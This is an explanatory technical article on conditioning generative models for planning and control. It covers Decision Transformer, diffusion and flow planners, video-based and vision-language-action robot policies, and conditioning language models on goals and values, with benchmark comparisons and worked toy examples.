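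Emmons and colleagues suspect that conditioning on locations helps the model generalise across space. A failed run through the maze has a return of zero whichever way the robot went, but its location labels still show how to get from one corner to another. The comparison slightly favours goal conditioning, because they had to know what the reward was for to use it, whereas return conditioning needs only the rewards themselves.

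### Inferring a plan before acting

Latent Plan Transformer separates choosing a plan from carrying it out. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction*, represent the plan as a vector of numbers, $z$, that influences both the trajectory $\tau$ and its return $y$:

$$p(\tau, y, z) = p(z)\,p(\tau \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)$$

The vector is latent, meaning it doesn't appear in the data. During training, the system searches for vectors that account for both each recorded trajectory and its total return, and adjusts the model to fit. It doesn't need the reward at each step. In the town example, one region of possible vectors might correspond to the bridge and another to the hill, although nobody labels them.

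Given a desired return, the system samples a plan from

$$p(z \mid y) \propto p(z)\,p(y \mid z)$$

The model starts from a random vector $z$ and adjusts it in small steps. Each step moves $z$ towards values that make the desired return $y$ more probable while staying plausible under the prior, and adds a little noise. Raising $p(y \mid z)$ to a power above 1 gives the desired return more influence relative to the prior.

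The plan $z$ then stays fixed while a transformer chooses each action from the plan and the recent states and actions, with no return-to-go to update. The agent can still respond to events because $z$ is not a list of actions. Latent Plan Transformer averaged 0.99 and Decision Transformer 0.80 in Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1.

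The biggest gains came when the models received only the total return of each trajectory. On one set of recordings of a simulated hopping robot, Latent Plan Transformer scored 89.9 with extra weight on the target, while Decision Transformer scored 50.8. However, Latent Plan Transformer did poorly in the largest of the mazes for the four-legged robot, and Kong and colleagues left those results out of their main comparison.

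### Comparison with value-based learning

The main alternative for learning from a fixed set of records is value-based learning, which estimates the return to expect after each action and favours the actions with the highest estimates. It updates each estimate using the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state, so information about a distant reward travels backwards one step at a time. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), from 2020, is the usual comparison. It keeps its estimates low to avoid overrating actions that the data barely cover.

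Hindsight labels have a clear advantage when rewards come late. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room, and open a door in the third. It received a reward only for reaching the door with the key. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. But copying only the successful trajectories gave 95.1%, so the gain came from sorting the data by final outcome and the transformer added nothing. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* treats this kind of filtering as a simple instance of RvS.

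The results are less clear when rewards arrive at every step. Chen and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both compared their models with published CQL scores. Emmons and colleagues had rerun CQL on corrected versions of the walking datasets, and the new scores were much higher. The averages below use a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert:

| Datasets | Conditioned model | CQL as published | CQL rerun |
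|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking datasets | Decision Transformer: 74.7 | 63.9 | 80.6 |
| Six of the same nine | Latent Plan Transformer: 65.8 | 50.5 | 71.3 |

Both conditioned models lose their lead when compared with the rerun of CQL. The comparison in the second row puts Latent Plan Transformer at a disadvantage, because it received only total returns while CQL received every reward. CQL is also difficult to reproduce, as the rerun averaged 18.9 on the kitchen tasks, compared with 48.2 in the published results. Latent Plan Transformer beat both versions of CQL on the two kitchen datasets where Kong and colleagues tested it.

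In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' own comparison, two newer value-based methods won on most of the datasets. Decision Transformer did best when the data were good but scarce, on a dataset of 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand manipulating a pen. With 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task, the value-based methods matched it. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) notes that the usual benchmarks are also deterministic or nearly so, which suits conditioning.

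These comparisons use value-based methods from 2020 and 2021, so the scores are better evidence about when conditioning helps than about how it ranks in 2026. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, published in August 2026, still presents conditioning on a goal or reward as a common approach.

More recently, Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *GenPlan*, criticized choosing one action at a time. They argue that RvS methods often struggle when subtasks have to happen in a certain order, because an action that looks good now can lead to a dead end later. Decision Transformer succeeded at the task with the key and the door, but it had trained on that same task. Karthikeyan and Pant instead trained models on demonstrations of reaching a single goal, then tested them on missions with several goals and locked doors. Their model drafts the goals, states and actions of a whole plan together and refines the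 draft over several passes. They report that it beat the best existing methods by more than 10% on these harder missions.

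## How does a diffusion model produce a whole plan at once?

A diffusion planner generates the whole trajectory together, whereas a return-conditioned policy picks one action at a time. The planner starts from random numbers and adjusts every step of the trajectory a little at a time, until the trajectory resembles the recorded ones and meets the target. This works very well for finding routes through mazes. Early versions were much worse at controlling complicated robot bodies, a problem that several later designs address.

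### From noise to a trajectory

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, we take a recorded example, mix in some random noise, and have a neural network predict the noise from the mixture. If $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\tau^i$ is the trajectory at noise level $i$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, training minimises the average of

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\|^2$$

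To generate something new, we start with pure noise and repeatedly remove part of the predicted noise. For a walk through the town, the first draft would be a cloud of points scattered over the map. Over perhaps 100 rounds, the points would move onto the streets and line up into a path.

Diffuser (Janner et al.) represents a trajectory as an array with one column per time step. Each column contains the state at that step, with the action taken below it.

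The network processes this array much as an image model processes a picture, but its filters slide only along the time axis. Each filter covers a few neighbouring columns, so a single round can only make each step fit the steps around it. Over many rounds, these local corrections make the whole plan coherent. The size of the initial noise array sets the length of the plan, which was 32 steps for walking robots and 384 for the largest maze.

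To act for reward, Diffuser runs this loop:

1. Observe the current state and fill the array with noise.
2. Remove some noise from all the columns together, and push the result towards a higher predicted return.
3. Overwrite the first state in the array with the current state, so that the plan starts from the right place.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone, which takes 20 rounds for the walking robots.
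5. Carry out the first action, observe the new state, and start again.

The push in step 2 is known as classifier guidance, a technique from image generation. It needs a second network, $J$, which predicts the return of a trajectory that still contains noise. In each round the diffusion model gives a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ for the next, slightly cleaner draft. Diffuser then samples from

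$$\mathcal{N}(\mu + c\,\Sigma\,\nabla J(\mu),\ \Sigma)$$

The gradient $\nabla J(\mu)$ gives the change to each state and action that raises the predicted return fastest, and $c$ scales that change. Since the weight on a trajectory is $\exp(R(\tau))$, following the gradient of the return moves the draft towards trajectories with more weight. Multiplying the gradient by $c$ corresponds to a temperature of $1/c$. The result is approximate because it assumes that the weight varies smoothly around the current draft.

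Diffuser can plan for a goal without a gradient. In every round, it overwrites the first state with the current state and the last state with the goal, and the columns in between gradually form a path that joins the two. This method is called inpainting, after the repair of damaged pictures.

### Why the plan can't simply run forwards

A language model chooses each word based only on the words before it, but in a plan with a fixed end, the early steps also depend on the end. In the town, a model that generates walks from start to finish without a target turns left 60% of the time, and only one in ten of those walks reaches the museum. If we introduce the museum only at the last step, it is too late to change the first turn. We need $p(s_1 \mid s_0, s_T)$, the probability of the next state given both the present state and the final one, but the forward model only gives $p(s_1 \mid s_0)$.

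Doob's formula produces a conditioned walk in order, but we first have to compute its corrections backwards from the museum. A goal-conditioned policy learns to approximate those corrections from labelled data. In each case, information about the end is needed before the first step. Diffuser supplies it by generating both ends of the plan together. It can also hold a state in the middle of the plan fixed, without any training for that particular task.

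### What Diffuser could do

Janner and colleagues compared Diffuser with two value-based methods, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), and with model predictive path integral control (MPPI). MPPI searches over rollouts by trying many random variations on a sequence of actions and favouring those with high returns.

| Tasks | Diffuser | IQL | CQL | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with a fixed goal | 119.5 | 47.0 | 7.7 | 16.2 |
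| Mazes with a new goal each time | 129.4 | 16.9 | – | 21.5 |
| Block stacking | 54.4 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Nine walking datasets | 77.5 | 77.0 | 77.6 | – |

In the Maze2D maze tasks, the agent earns a reward only while it is at the goal, which can be hundreds of steps away. The data came from a controller travelling between random places. A score of 100 matches a reference expert. MPPI had the true dynamics of the maze, so prediction errors can't explain its low score. The more likely reason is that every variation that falls short of the goal earns zero, so the search can't distinguish plans that nearly reach the goal from plans that go the wrong way. When the goal moved, Diffuser needed only a new final state. IQL, retrained to take the goal as an input, did much worse than before.

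These scores reflect the ability to find a route more than the ability to follow one. *Diffusion Forcing* (2024), which introduces a competing planner, points out that Diffuser's maze code ignores the generated actions and uses a hand-written controller to steer from one planned position to the next. Diffuser's score drops sharply if the agent carries out the generated actions. IQL, by contrast, has to choose every action itself. *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026) addresses another problem with this kind of test. The last planned position is the goal, so a controller with unlimited time might get there just by heading towards it, however bad the rest of the plan is. Its tests therefore limit the time, and the controller steers for the second-to-last position once the plan runs out.

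In the block-stacking tests, a simulated robot arm had to build a tower in any order, build one in a given order, or rearrange blocks to match a pattern. Janner and colleagues trained one model on 10,000 demonstrations and changed only the weight $h(\tau)$ between tasks. For the ordered tower, they combined a classifier that recognises the right final arrangement with a term that favours contact between the arm and the right block early in the plan. Diffuser scored between 45 and 59 on each task, where 100 is a perfect stack. CQL, a value-based method, scored 24.4 on the any-order tower and zero on the other two tasks, where the goal varied. These results are good evidence that a separate $h$ makes planning more flexible.

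On the walking tasks, Diffuser scored about the same as the value-based methods. A walking robot earns reward at every step and has little need to plan far ahead. Janner and colleagues took the CQL scores from the paper that introduced IQL, so their CQL average differs from the two given earlier.

Janner and colleagues also tried Diffuser as a dynamics model inside MPPI, where it did no better than random. They conclude that its strength comes from combining the model with the planner rather than from more accurate predictions. The result shows that being good at generating plans doesn't make a model useful for an ordinary search. Diffusion models might still be suited to search, since Diffuser may have failed here only because MPPI's random variations were unlike anything in its training data.

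Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, searched for good plans using two diffusion models, one to propose sequences of actions and another to predict their results. The system scores the proposals by predicted return and uses the best. It clearly beat earlier planners of the same type and was competitive with the best reinforcement learning methods. According to *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026), Zhou and colleagues attribute the gains to predicting many steps together, which reduces the build-up of errors. Accurate prediction over many steps can therefore help, provided that the search tries plausible actions.

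### Decision Diffuser

Decision Diffuser, by Ajay and colleagues, does not use the separate return predictor. They argue that a predictor trained on a fixed dataset can overrate actions that rarely appear in the data, and that the predictor's gradient then pushes plans towards those actions.

Their method, classifier-free guidance, trains one network to predict noise both with and without a label $y$, such as the trajectory's return. During training, they blank out the label a quarter of the time. To plan, they combine the two predictions:

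$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing) + \omega\left[\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, y) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing)\right]$$

where $\varnothing$ is the blank label. The bracket isolates the difference that the label makes. Setting $\omega = 1$ gives ordinary conditioning, and a higher value exaggerates the difference. Ajay and colleagues used values from 1.2 to 1.8. They scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1 and always asked for 1.

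*Guided Flows for Generative Modeling and Decision Making* gives the distribution that this is meant to sample from, $p(\tau)^{1-\omega}\,p(\tau \mid y)^{\omega}$. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to

$$p(\tau)\,p(y \mid \tau)^{\omega}$$

which is again the general recipe, with $p(y \mid \tau)^{\omega}$ as the weight. Suppose we use it to generate only the first turn of the walk to the museum. With $\omega = 1$, the probability of turning right is 0.77, as before. With $\omega = 2$, the weights become 0.40 × 0.50² for right and 0.60 × 0.10² for left, and the probability of turning right rises to 0.94. The match between this formula and the actual samples is only approximate, and it isn't clear how close it is in practice.

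Decision Diffuser also generates only states. A small network called an inverse dynamics model then infers the action that leads from each state to the next. Ajay and colleagues had noticed that the forces on a robot's joints change abruptly from step to step, which makes them hard to generate. They tested this explanation with a simulated arm pushing a block. When the actions were smooth changes of position, the success rate was 87.3% if they were generated along with the states and 87.8% if they were inferred afterwards. When the actions were joint forces, the rates were 71.8% and 84.7%.

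On the nine walking datasets, Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser. On the kitchen tasks, it scored 61, compared with 51.2 for CQL. In the block-pushing task with joint forces, Decision Diffuser's lead over Diffuser and CQL nearly disappeared once random actions replaced 10% of the chosen ones.

The label can also be a constraint or a skill, and we can combine several by adding up their brackets:

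$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing) + \omega \sum_{j} \left[\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, y_j) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing)\right]$$

This is how the robot with two circles ended up in the ring between them 91.3% of the time. Ajay and colleagues also trained a model on a four-legged robot's separate gaits, with 2,500 demonstrations of each. Given the labels for bounding and pacing together, the robot switched between the two within a single run. It bounded 60.1% of the time and paced 38.5%, according to a classifier trained to recognise the gaits. Feeding both labels into the network as one input failed completely, because the network had never been trained on such an input.

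The sum assumes that the labels are independent given the trajectory, though Ajay and colleagues found that this needn't hold strictly. The labels must be compatible, however, or the model produces incoherent behaviour. The method can express "and" and "not", but it can't directly express "or".

### Faster plans

Planning afresh before every action is slow. Decision Diffuser took 1.26 seconds per action with 100 rounds of denoising. Janner and colleagues introduced a faster method, which adds a little noise to the previous plan and denoises it instead of starting from pure noise. With this method, Decision Diffuser performed just as well with 40 rounds, which took 0.48 seconds. Using only five rounds took 0.06 seconds and lowered the score by less than 20%.

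Flow matching changes the generative process itself. In its simplest form, we draw a straight line from a random array $x_0$ to a recorded trajectory $x_1$, pick a point on it,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

and train a network to predict the direction of travel, $x_1 - x_0$. To generate a plan, we start from noise and follow the predicted directions from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. Classifier-free guidance carries over, with directions in place of noise predictions.

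In *Guided Flows*, a flow model and a diffusion model averaged about the same score on the nine walking datasets (79 and 78). On the hopping robot, the flow model needed only 10 steps to match its own 200-step result, while the diffusion model needed 100. Each step took about the same time in both models, so the flow model produced plans roughly ten times faster. On one set of recordings of the hopping robot, the score rose from 64 without extra guidance to 84 with a guidance weight of 3.

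### Which design choices matter?

By 2025, diffusion planners differed in so many ways that it was hard to tell why one beat another. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and tested over 6,000 models, changing one component at a time from the best design they had found. Their results support generating states and inferring the actions, which made little difference in simple mazes but helped a lot with robot bodies. Including only every few time steps in the plan helped in almost every case, since the same number of columns then covers more of the future. A transformer beat the older image-style network on 8 of 9 tasks, but making it deeper did not reliably help.

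Lu and colleagues' most surprising result is that sampling without guidance can beat guidance. They drew many plans with only the current state fixed, then used a critic, a network that predicts returns, to pick the best. This worked better than both kinds of guidance in the mazes, but slightly worse than classifier-free guidance in the kitchen. They suggest that the difference comes from the data. The maze data contain plenty of nearly optimal runs, so some of the unguided plans will be good, whereas most kitchen runs are mediocre, so the model needs guidance to produce good plans. Three sets of tasks aren't enough to establish this. Lu and colleagues also note that classifier-free guidance conditions on the same return throughout, although the return still available changes as the task goes on.

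The winning method combines conditioning with search. It conditions the model on where the agent is and uses the reward only to score finished plans. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) goes further and runs a tree search over diffusion plans.

Lu and colleagues combined the best choices into a planner called Diffusion Veteran and compared it with published scores. "Ant mazes" are mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, and DQL is a diffusion policy, which generates only the next action and no plan:

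| Tasks | Diffuser | DQL, as rerun by another group | Diffusion Veteran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 54.1 | 60.3 | 83.8 |
| Ant mazes | 13.3 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Maze2D | 119.5 | 159.8 | 163.6 |

Diffusion Veteran does much better than Diffuser in the ant mazes, but its lead over DQL is large only in the kitchen, where the robot has to complete several chores. DQL beat every diffusion planner on the walking tasks. Generating a whole plan at once therefore seems to help most when success depends on a sequence of distant results.

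### Distant goals and the length of the plan

Newer planners often split the problem in two, with one model generating subgoals along the route and another producing the actions to reach the next one. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use classifier-free guidance for the subgoals. They explain why this might beat value estimates with the example of an agent in a corridor, whose goal is $T$ steps to the right. A value-based planner compares a subgoal $k$ steps to the right with one $k$ steps to the left. If its estimates of distance have random errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times the true distance, it picks the wrong side with probability

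$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{(T/k)^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the planner is wrong 8% of the time when the goal is 10 subgoals away, and 39% of the time when it is 50 away. The two subgoals are almost equally far from a distant goal, so small relative errors hide the difference.

A generative model doesn't make this comparison, but it can still generate a subgoal on the wrong side. It does better than the value-based planner only if it makes this mistake less often. The argument doesn't establish that it does, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's errors may also grow with distance or with sparser data. They do report better results than earlier methods on a range of tasks, especially in mazes.

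The number of subgoals matters too. In the furniture-assembly tests in *HDFlow* (2026), 20 subgoals worked better than 10 or 30 in every setting.

*HorizonFlow* (Oh, Jang and Lee, 2026) addresses a related weakness of inpainting. Fixing both ends of a plan and the number of columns between them also fixes the travel time. With too few columns, Diffuser's path may cut through walls, and with too many it takes detours to fill the time. HorizonFlow starts with only the current state and the goal. A network estimates how many points are missing from each gap and inserts them as noise, while flow matching moves the existing points into place. The system generates 16 routes of subgoals this way and keeps the one with the fewest points. A second model of the same kind then generates actions towards the first subgoal.

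Oh and colleagues tested it on mazes from OGBench, a newer benchmark for reaching goals from recorded data. The figures below are success rates in per cent, averaged over three maze sizes. SAW had the highest average of the value-based methods they compared:

| Body to steer | Diffuser | SAW | HorizonFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 95 | 83 | 99 |
| Four-legged robot | 48 | 87 | 92 |
| Humanoid robot | 15 | 56 | 91 |
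| All nine mazes | 52.6 | 75.4 | 94.2 |

Diffuser still beats SAW when steering a point, but falls far behind when it also has to control legs. This fits the earlier evidence that its routes are better than its actions.

HorizonFlow's lead depends heavily on choosing among several routes. With a single route, its average success was 56.2%, well below SAW's. Determining the length while generating the route also helped. In the largest maze for the four-legged robot, a single HorizonFlow route succeeded 41.9% of the time, compared with 15.7% when a separate network chose the length in advance. By default, HorizonFlow replans after every action. When Oh and colleagues had it complete each generated sequence of actions before replanning, average success fell from 94.3% to 57.2%. Replanning after every action takes about 8.5 milliseconds of computation per step, so it is no longer the obstacle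 it was for Decision Diffuser. All these mazes are deterministic, and Oh and colleagues leave open whether picking the shortest route would still work if chance affected the outcome.

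## Can the target be a goal or a value stated in words?

A diffusion planner's goal is usually a state, such as a position in a maze, but people mostly state goals in words. A model can condition on words if it has learned from examples that come with descriptions. In 2026, robots can follow many instructions that were missing from their training data, though less reliably than familiar ones. Values are harder targets because a value such as "act honestly" doesn't describe an end state. A model has to rely on how people write about honest conduct, and what they write may be wrong.

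### From an instruction to a video

The instruction "put a red block right of a cyan block" gives a robot neither a reward nor a position to steer towards. Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, turned such instructions into plans by generating a video first. Their system, UniPi, gives a diffusion model the current camera image and the instruction, and the model generates a video of the robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model, like the one in Decision Diffuser, then infers the actions that lead from each frame to the next:

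$$p(x_{1:H}, a \mid x_0, c) = p(x_{1:H} \mid x_0, c)\; p(a \mid x_{0:H})$$

Here $x_0$ is the current image, $c$ is the instruction, $x_1$ to $x_H$ are the frames of the video, and $a$ is the sequence of actions. The instruction appears only in the first factor, so the video model can learn what "right of" looks like from any captioned video, even one that doesn't record actions. Only the small second model needs data from the particular robot.

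Diffuser fixes the start of a plan by overwriting the first state in every round. Du and colleagues found that this worked poorly for video because later frames drifted from the real scene. They instead trained the model with the current image as an input, which raised success at placing blocks from 13.2% to 52.4%. They also had the model generate a few widely spaced frames first and then fill the gaps. This helped most with instructions about how blocks should be positioned relative to each other, where success rose from 39.4% to 53.2%.

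UniPi was trained on 200,000 videos of a simulated robot arm, with 30% of the instructions held back for testing. On the held-back instructions, it succeeded at 60.1% of the placing tasks and 46.1% of the tasks about relative positions. None of the four systems that predicted actions directly exceeded 13.2%. The test instructions combined familiar blocks and relations in new ways, so the result is evidence that UniPi can recombine what it has seen, but not that it can produce new kinds of movement.

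Du and colleagues also trained a version on 14 million captioned videos and several thousand recordings of real robots. They report a 77.1% success rate, but no robot carried out these plans. Success meant that a classifier labeled the last frame of the generated video as showing a completed task.

### Robots that follow instructions

Most instruction-following robots choose actions without first generating a video. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a model of images and text, then learns from robot demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction directly into actions. It is a goal-conditioned policy in which a sentence, rather than a state, specifies the goal.

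*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model that generates 50 steps of movement at a time by flow matching. A second model can generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which gives the policy a picture to aim for as well as the instruction in words. The policy often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from the training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot. The training data had no laundry tasks for one of these robots, but the policy folded shirts with it successfully 80% of the time. Ten expert human operators, who had never folded shirts with that robot either, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

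Long unfamiliar tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, were too complex for a single instruction. A person had to coach the robot with a series of short commands, though a model trained on those commands could later do the coaching. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is so large and varied that they can't always tell which tasks are really new.

World action models use UniPi's idea, but generate the video and the actions together. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called DreamZero, built from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. After each burst of movement, DreamZero replaces the predicted frames with real camera images, so errors in the video don't accumulate. It plans about seven times a second, while UniPi could take a minute to generate a video. *Zero-WAM* (2026) introduces a similar model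 that accepts either an instruction or a video of a person doing the task.

| System | What was new | Measure | Result | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Tasks, or tasks on that robot | Success | 60–80% | – |
| DreamZero, two-armed robot | Ten tasks, such as ironing | Progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| DreamZero, one-armed robot | Twenty tasks | Success | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| Zero-WAM | Seven simulated tasks | Success | 47.0% | 17.5% |

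The robots and tasks differ too much to rank the systems from the table. Progress also includes credit for unfinished tasks, so the one-armed robot's average progress was 49%, more than twice its success rate.

New movements seem harder than new wording. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* had progress scores of 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.76 with new instructions and 0.54 with new actions. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) describes the model's successor as more dexterous and reliable.

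A robot can also do well on familiar tasks while making little use of the words. According to *APT* (2026), most VLAs treat an instruction as a label for a known task, so success collapses when the objects or skills are new. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

$$p(a \mid s, c) \propto p(a \mid s)\; p(c \mid s, a)$$

The first factor is habit, meaning what robots in the data usually did in scene $s$. If each scene in the data was paired with only one task, the scene alone is enough to predict the action, so the model can do well in training without learning the second factor.

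*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a small test that removed this shortcut. The same four objects lay in front of a real robot in all six tasks, so the robot could identify the task only from the instruction. A standard VLA made the same movement every time and never succeeded. The paper's method succeeded 50% of the time with the original wording and 40% with new wording.

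Ai and colleagues tested instructions that contradicted the training data. In the data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the test instruction was to do the opposite. Their model did much better than its predecessors. In another test, the model had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the reverse, and the generated pictures of the next scene were critical for success.

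### When the video shows success and the robot fails

Conditioning a video model on "the block reaches the goal" produces a video in which the block reaches the goal, but its motion may be physically impossible. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) gives examples in which the moving agent jumps straight to the goal, passes through a solid object, or appears in two places at once. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey, attributes such errors to training for visual likelihood instead of physical plausibility. A conventional planner avoids them because its model of the dynamics enforces physical constraints.

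*CASTER* (2026) therefore states as separate requirements that a plan must complete the task and that the robot's body and surroundings must allow the plan.

To measure the gap, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream.exe*, gave eight video models a picture of a scene and an instruction for each of 101 household tasks. They extracted the robot's motion from each generated video and had a simulated robot carry it out. One of the eight models, built for robots, supplied its own actions. The table shows the seven general-purpose models, with ratings of how physically plausible their videos looked:

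| Model | Plausibility, AI judges | Plausibility, human judges (1–5) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeedDance 2.0 | 2.13 | 3.77 | 16.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | 2.14 | 3.42 | 14.6% |
| Wan 2.7 | 2.12 | 3.60 | 13.6% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 2.04 | 2.23 | 11.2% |
| Veo 3.1 | 1.89 | 2.69 | 6.9% |
| Wan 2.2 | 2.08 | 2.55 | 4.4% |
| LTX 2.3 | 2.39 | 1.46 | 3.9% |

The AI judges gave their highest plausibility rating to the model that completed the fewest tasks. Across all the versions that Zhao and colleagues tested, the AI judges' ratings had a correlation of −0.03 with success. They conclude that visual quality is a poor guide to whether a plan will work, and say that the human ratings confirm this. But the same calculation with the human ratings gives a correlation of about 0.6, so the results are stronger evidence against automatic judges than against human ones. This is a reason for caution about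 figures like UniPi's 77.1%, which came from an automatic judge.

The low success rates are partly due to the conversion from video to motion. When Zhao and colleagues put recordings of real simulator runs through the same conversion, the robot completed only 60.4% of the tasks. With exact depth information it completed 98.1%, so most of the failures came from errors in estimating depth. The best video model still fell far short of 60.4%.

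A better method of converting generated video into robot actions can help. *TC-IDM* (Mi, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tracked the tool's path in the generated video and averaged 61.1% success in tests on real robots, but only 38.5% on unfamiliar tasks with deformable objects. The generated video can also serve as a demonstration. In *Entangle* (2026), a robot with no human recording of the task followed a generated video in which one hand pushes a pen holder forward and the other gathers three pens. This was a single example, so it doesn't show how often the approach works.

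Ye and colleagues trace most of DreamZero's failures to the video rather than the actions, because the robot faithfully carried out whatever the video showed. They expect better video models to make better robots, which seems right if a better video model is one that predicts the effects of the robot's actions more accurately. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the more convincing of two video models led to the wrong decision.

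### The same operation on text

A language model with a goal in its prompt generates text conditioned on that goal, as UniPi does with video. Given "How to reach the museum without crossing a bridge:", it samples a continuation from $p(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt})$, which can serve as a plan. Because the goal comes first, it can influence every later word, much as the return-to-go influences every action in Decision Transformer. The text can also consist of robot commands. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra on this task and notes that general-purpose models can now control robots directly, though their reliability varies.

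Developers usually train language models further on human preferences before releasing them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns to write text that earns a high score, with a penalty for departing from its original distribution. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that this is also conditioning. The objective is the same compromise between return and habit, applied to text instead of trajectories. Preference training builds the target into the model instead of supplying it in a prompt at each use.

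### Called successful, or actually successful

Suppose a model has learned from 100 online posts suggesting ways to the museum. Seventy recommend a shortcut through the park, and 30 recommend the lane. The map shows a gate on the far side of the park, so 42 of the 70 authors write that the shortcut works, although they haven't tried it, but the gate is always locked. The lane does work, and 15 of the 30 authors who recommend it say so.

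If we ask for a route that works, the model can condition only on what the authors wrote:

$$P(\text{park} \mid \text{called successful}) = \frac{42}{42 + 15} \approx 0.74$$

$$P(\text{park} \mid \text{succeeds}) = 0$$

The model has learned the posts perfectly and still sends us to a locked gate three times out of four. A million more posts of the same kind wouldn't help. In terms of the general recipe, the two targets put different weights on a plan $\tau$:

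$$h_{\text{called}}(\tau) = P(\text{called successful} \mid \tau), \qquad h_{\text{real}}(\tau) = P(\text{succeeds} \mid \tau)$$

They lead to the same plans only if people call plans successful in proportion to how often those plans succeed.

The earlier records of 100 walks showed who arrived, so they didn't have this problem. Neither do the returns that Decision Transformer learns from, if the rewards measure what we want. But UniPi's video captions and the labels in most text are only somebody's description.

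A large language model may do better than the example suggests. It may also have read a complaint about the locked gate, and a good prompt or preference training could give that complaint more influence. But this works only if someone wrote the truth down or the model can infer it from other text. Otherwise, someone has to try the route and add the result to the data.

### Conditioning on a value

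Honesty is harder to check than arrival at the museum. The weight $h$ comes from conduct that people have called honest, which includes returning a lost wallet but also a salesman's claim to be honest. A model conditioned on honesty could therefore produce answers that sound frank but aren't true. Korbak notes that internet text contains many false claims, which language models tend to imitate.

One remedy is to label the text. Korbak and colleagues (2023) used a scoring function to rate training text by how well it matched human preferences. The model learned to predict text given its rating, so users could then ask for text with a good rating. Bad examples remain useful for training, as they are for return-conditioned policies. This simple method produced better-aligned models than the other ways of using feedback in pretraining that they tested, and the models were more robust to hostile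 prompts. Using feedback from the start also tended to work better than adding it only in fine-tuning. However, the model also learns the scoring function's mistakes.

Ai and colleagues use the same method for robots. A prompt for π0.7 can include "Quality: 5", "Mistake: false" and a target duration. People assigned the quality and mistake labels after reviewing the recordings, so the labels are opinions about what a robot actually did.

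To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the demonstrations, each with and without labels. Models trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell, whereas adding worse demonstrations without labels could make the model worse. They set the target duration to one that the fastest 15% of recorded attempts had achieved, rather than the shortest imaginable.

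Vague values cause a different problem. Suppose 30 walkers described their walks as "considerate". Twenty meant that they kept to the main road to avoid disturbing anyone, and ten meant that they took the back streets and stopped to help people. A model conditioned on "considerate" will follow the first meaning two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time, rather than compromise between them, because conditioning keeps the proportions in the data. To get one meaning reliably, we have to describe it more precisely, and the data must contain examples that fit the description.

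### Several values at once

Values can also conflict, as when a user wants an answer that is both helpful and harmless but the most helpful answer carries some risk. SteerLM, a method from 2023, trains a language model on responses labelled with several attributes, and the user then asks for a particular combination. Rewards-in-Context, a related method, lets the user set how much each attribute matters and converts those weights into a combination to request from the model.

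Either way, the method needs one chosen combination before it can generate anything. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) point out in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* that people often know their trade-offs but not the best combination available. For example, a visitor might accept one extra block for each scenic street without knowing which combinations of length and scenery are possible in the town.

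Their method takes a sample $Y$ of combinations that occur in real data and scores each one by the user's trade-offs. It then adjusts the log-probability of each possible next token $x$:

$$\log \pi(x) + \frac{\gamma}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \hat r(y)\left[\log \pi(x \mid y) - \log \pi(x)\right]$$

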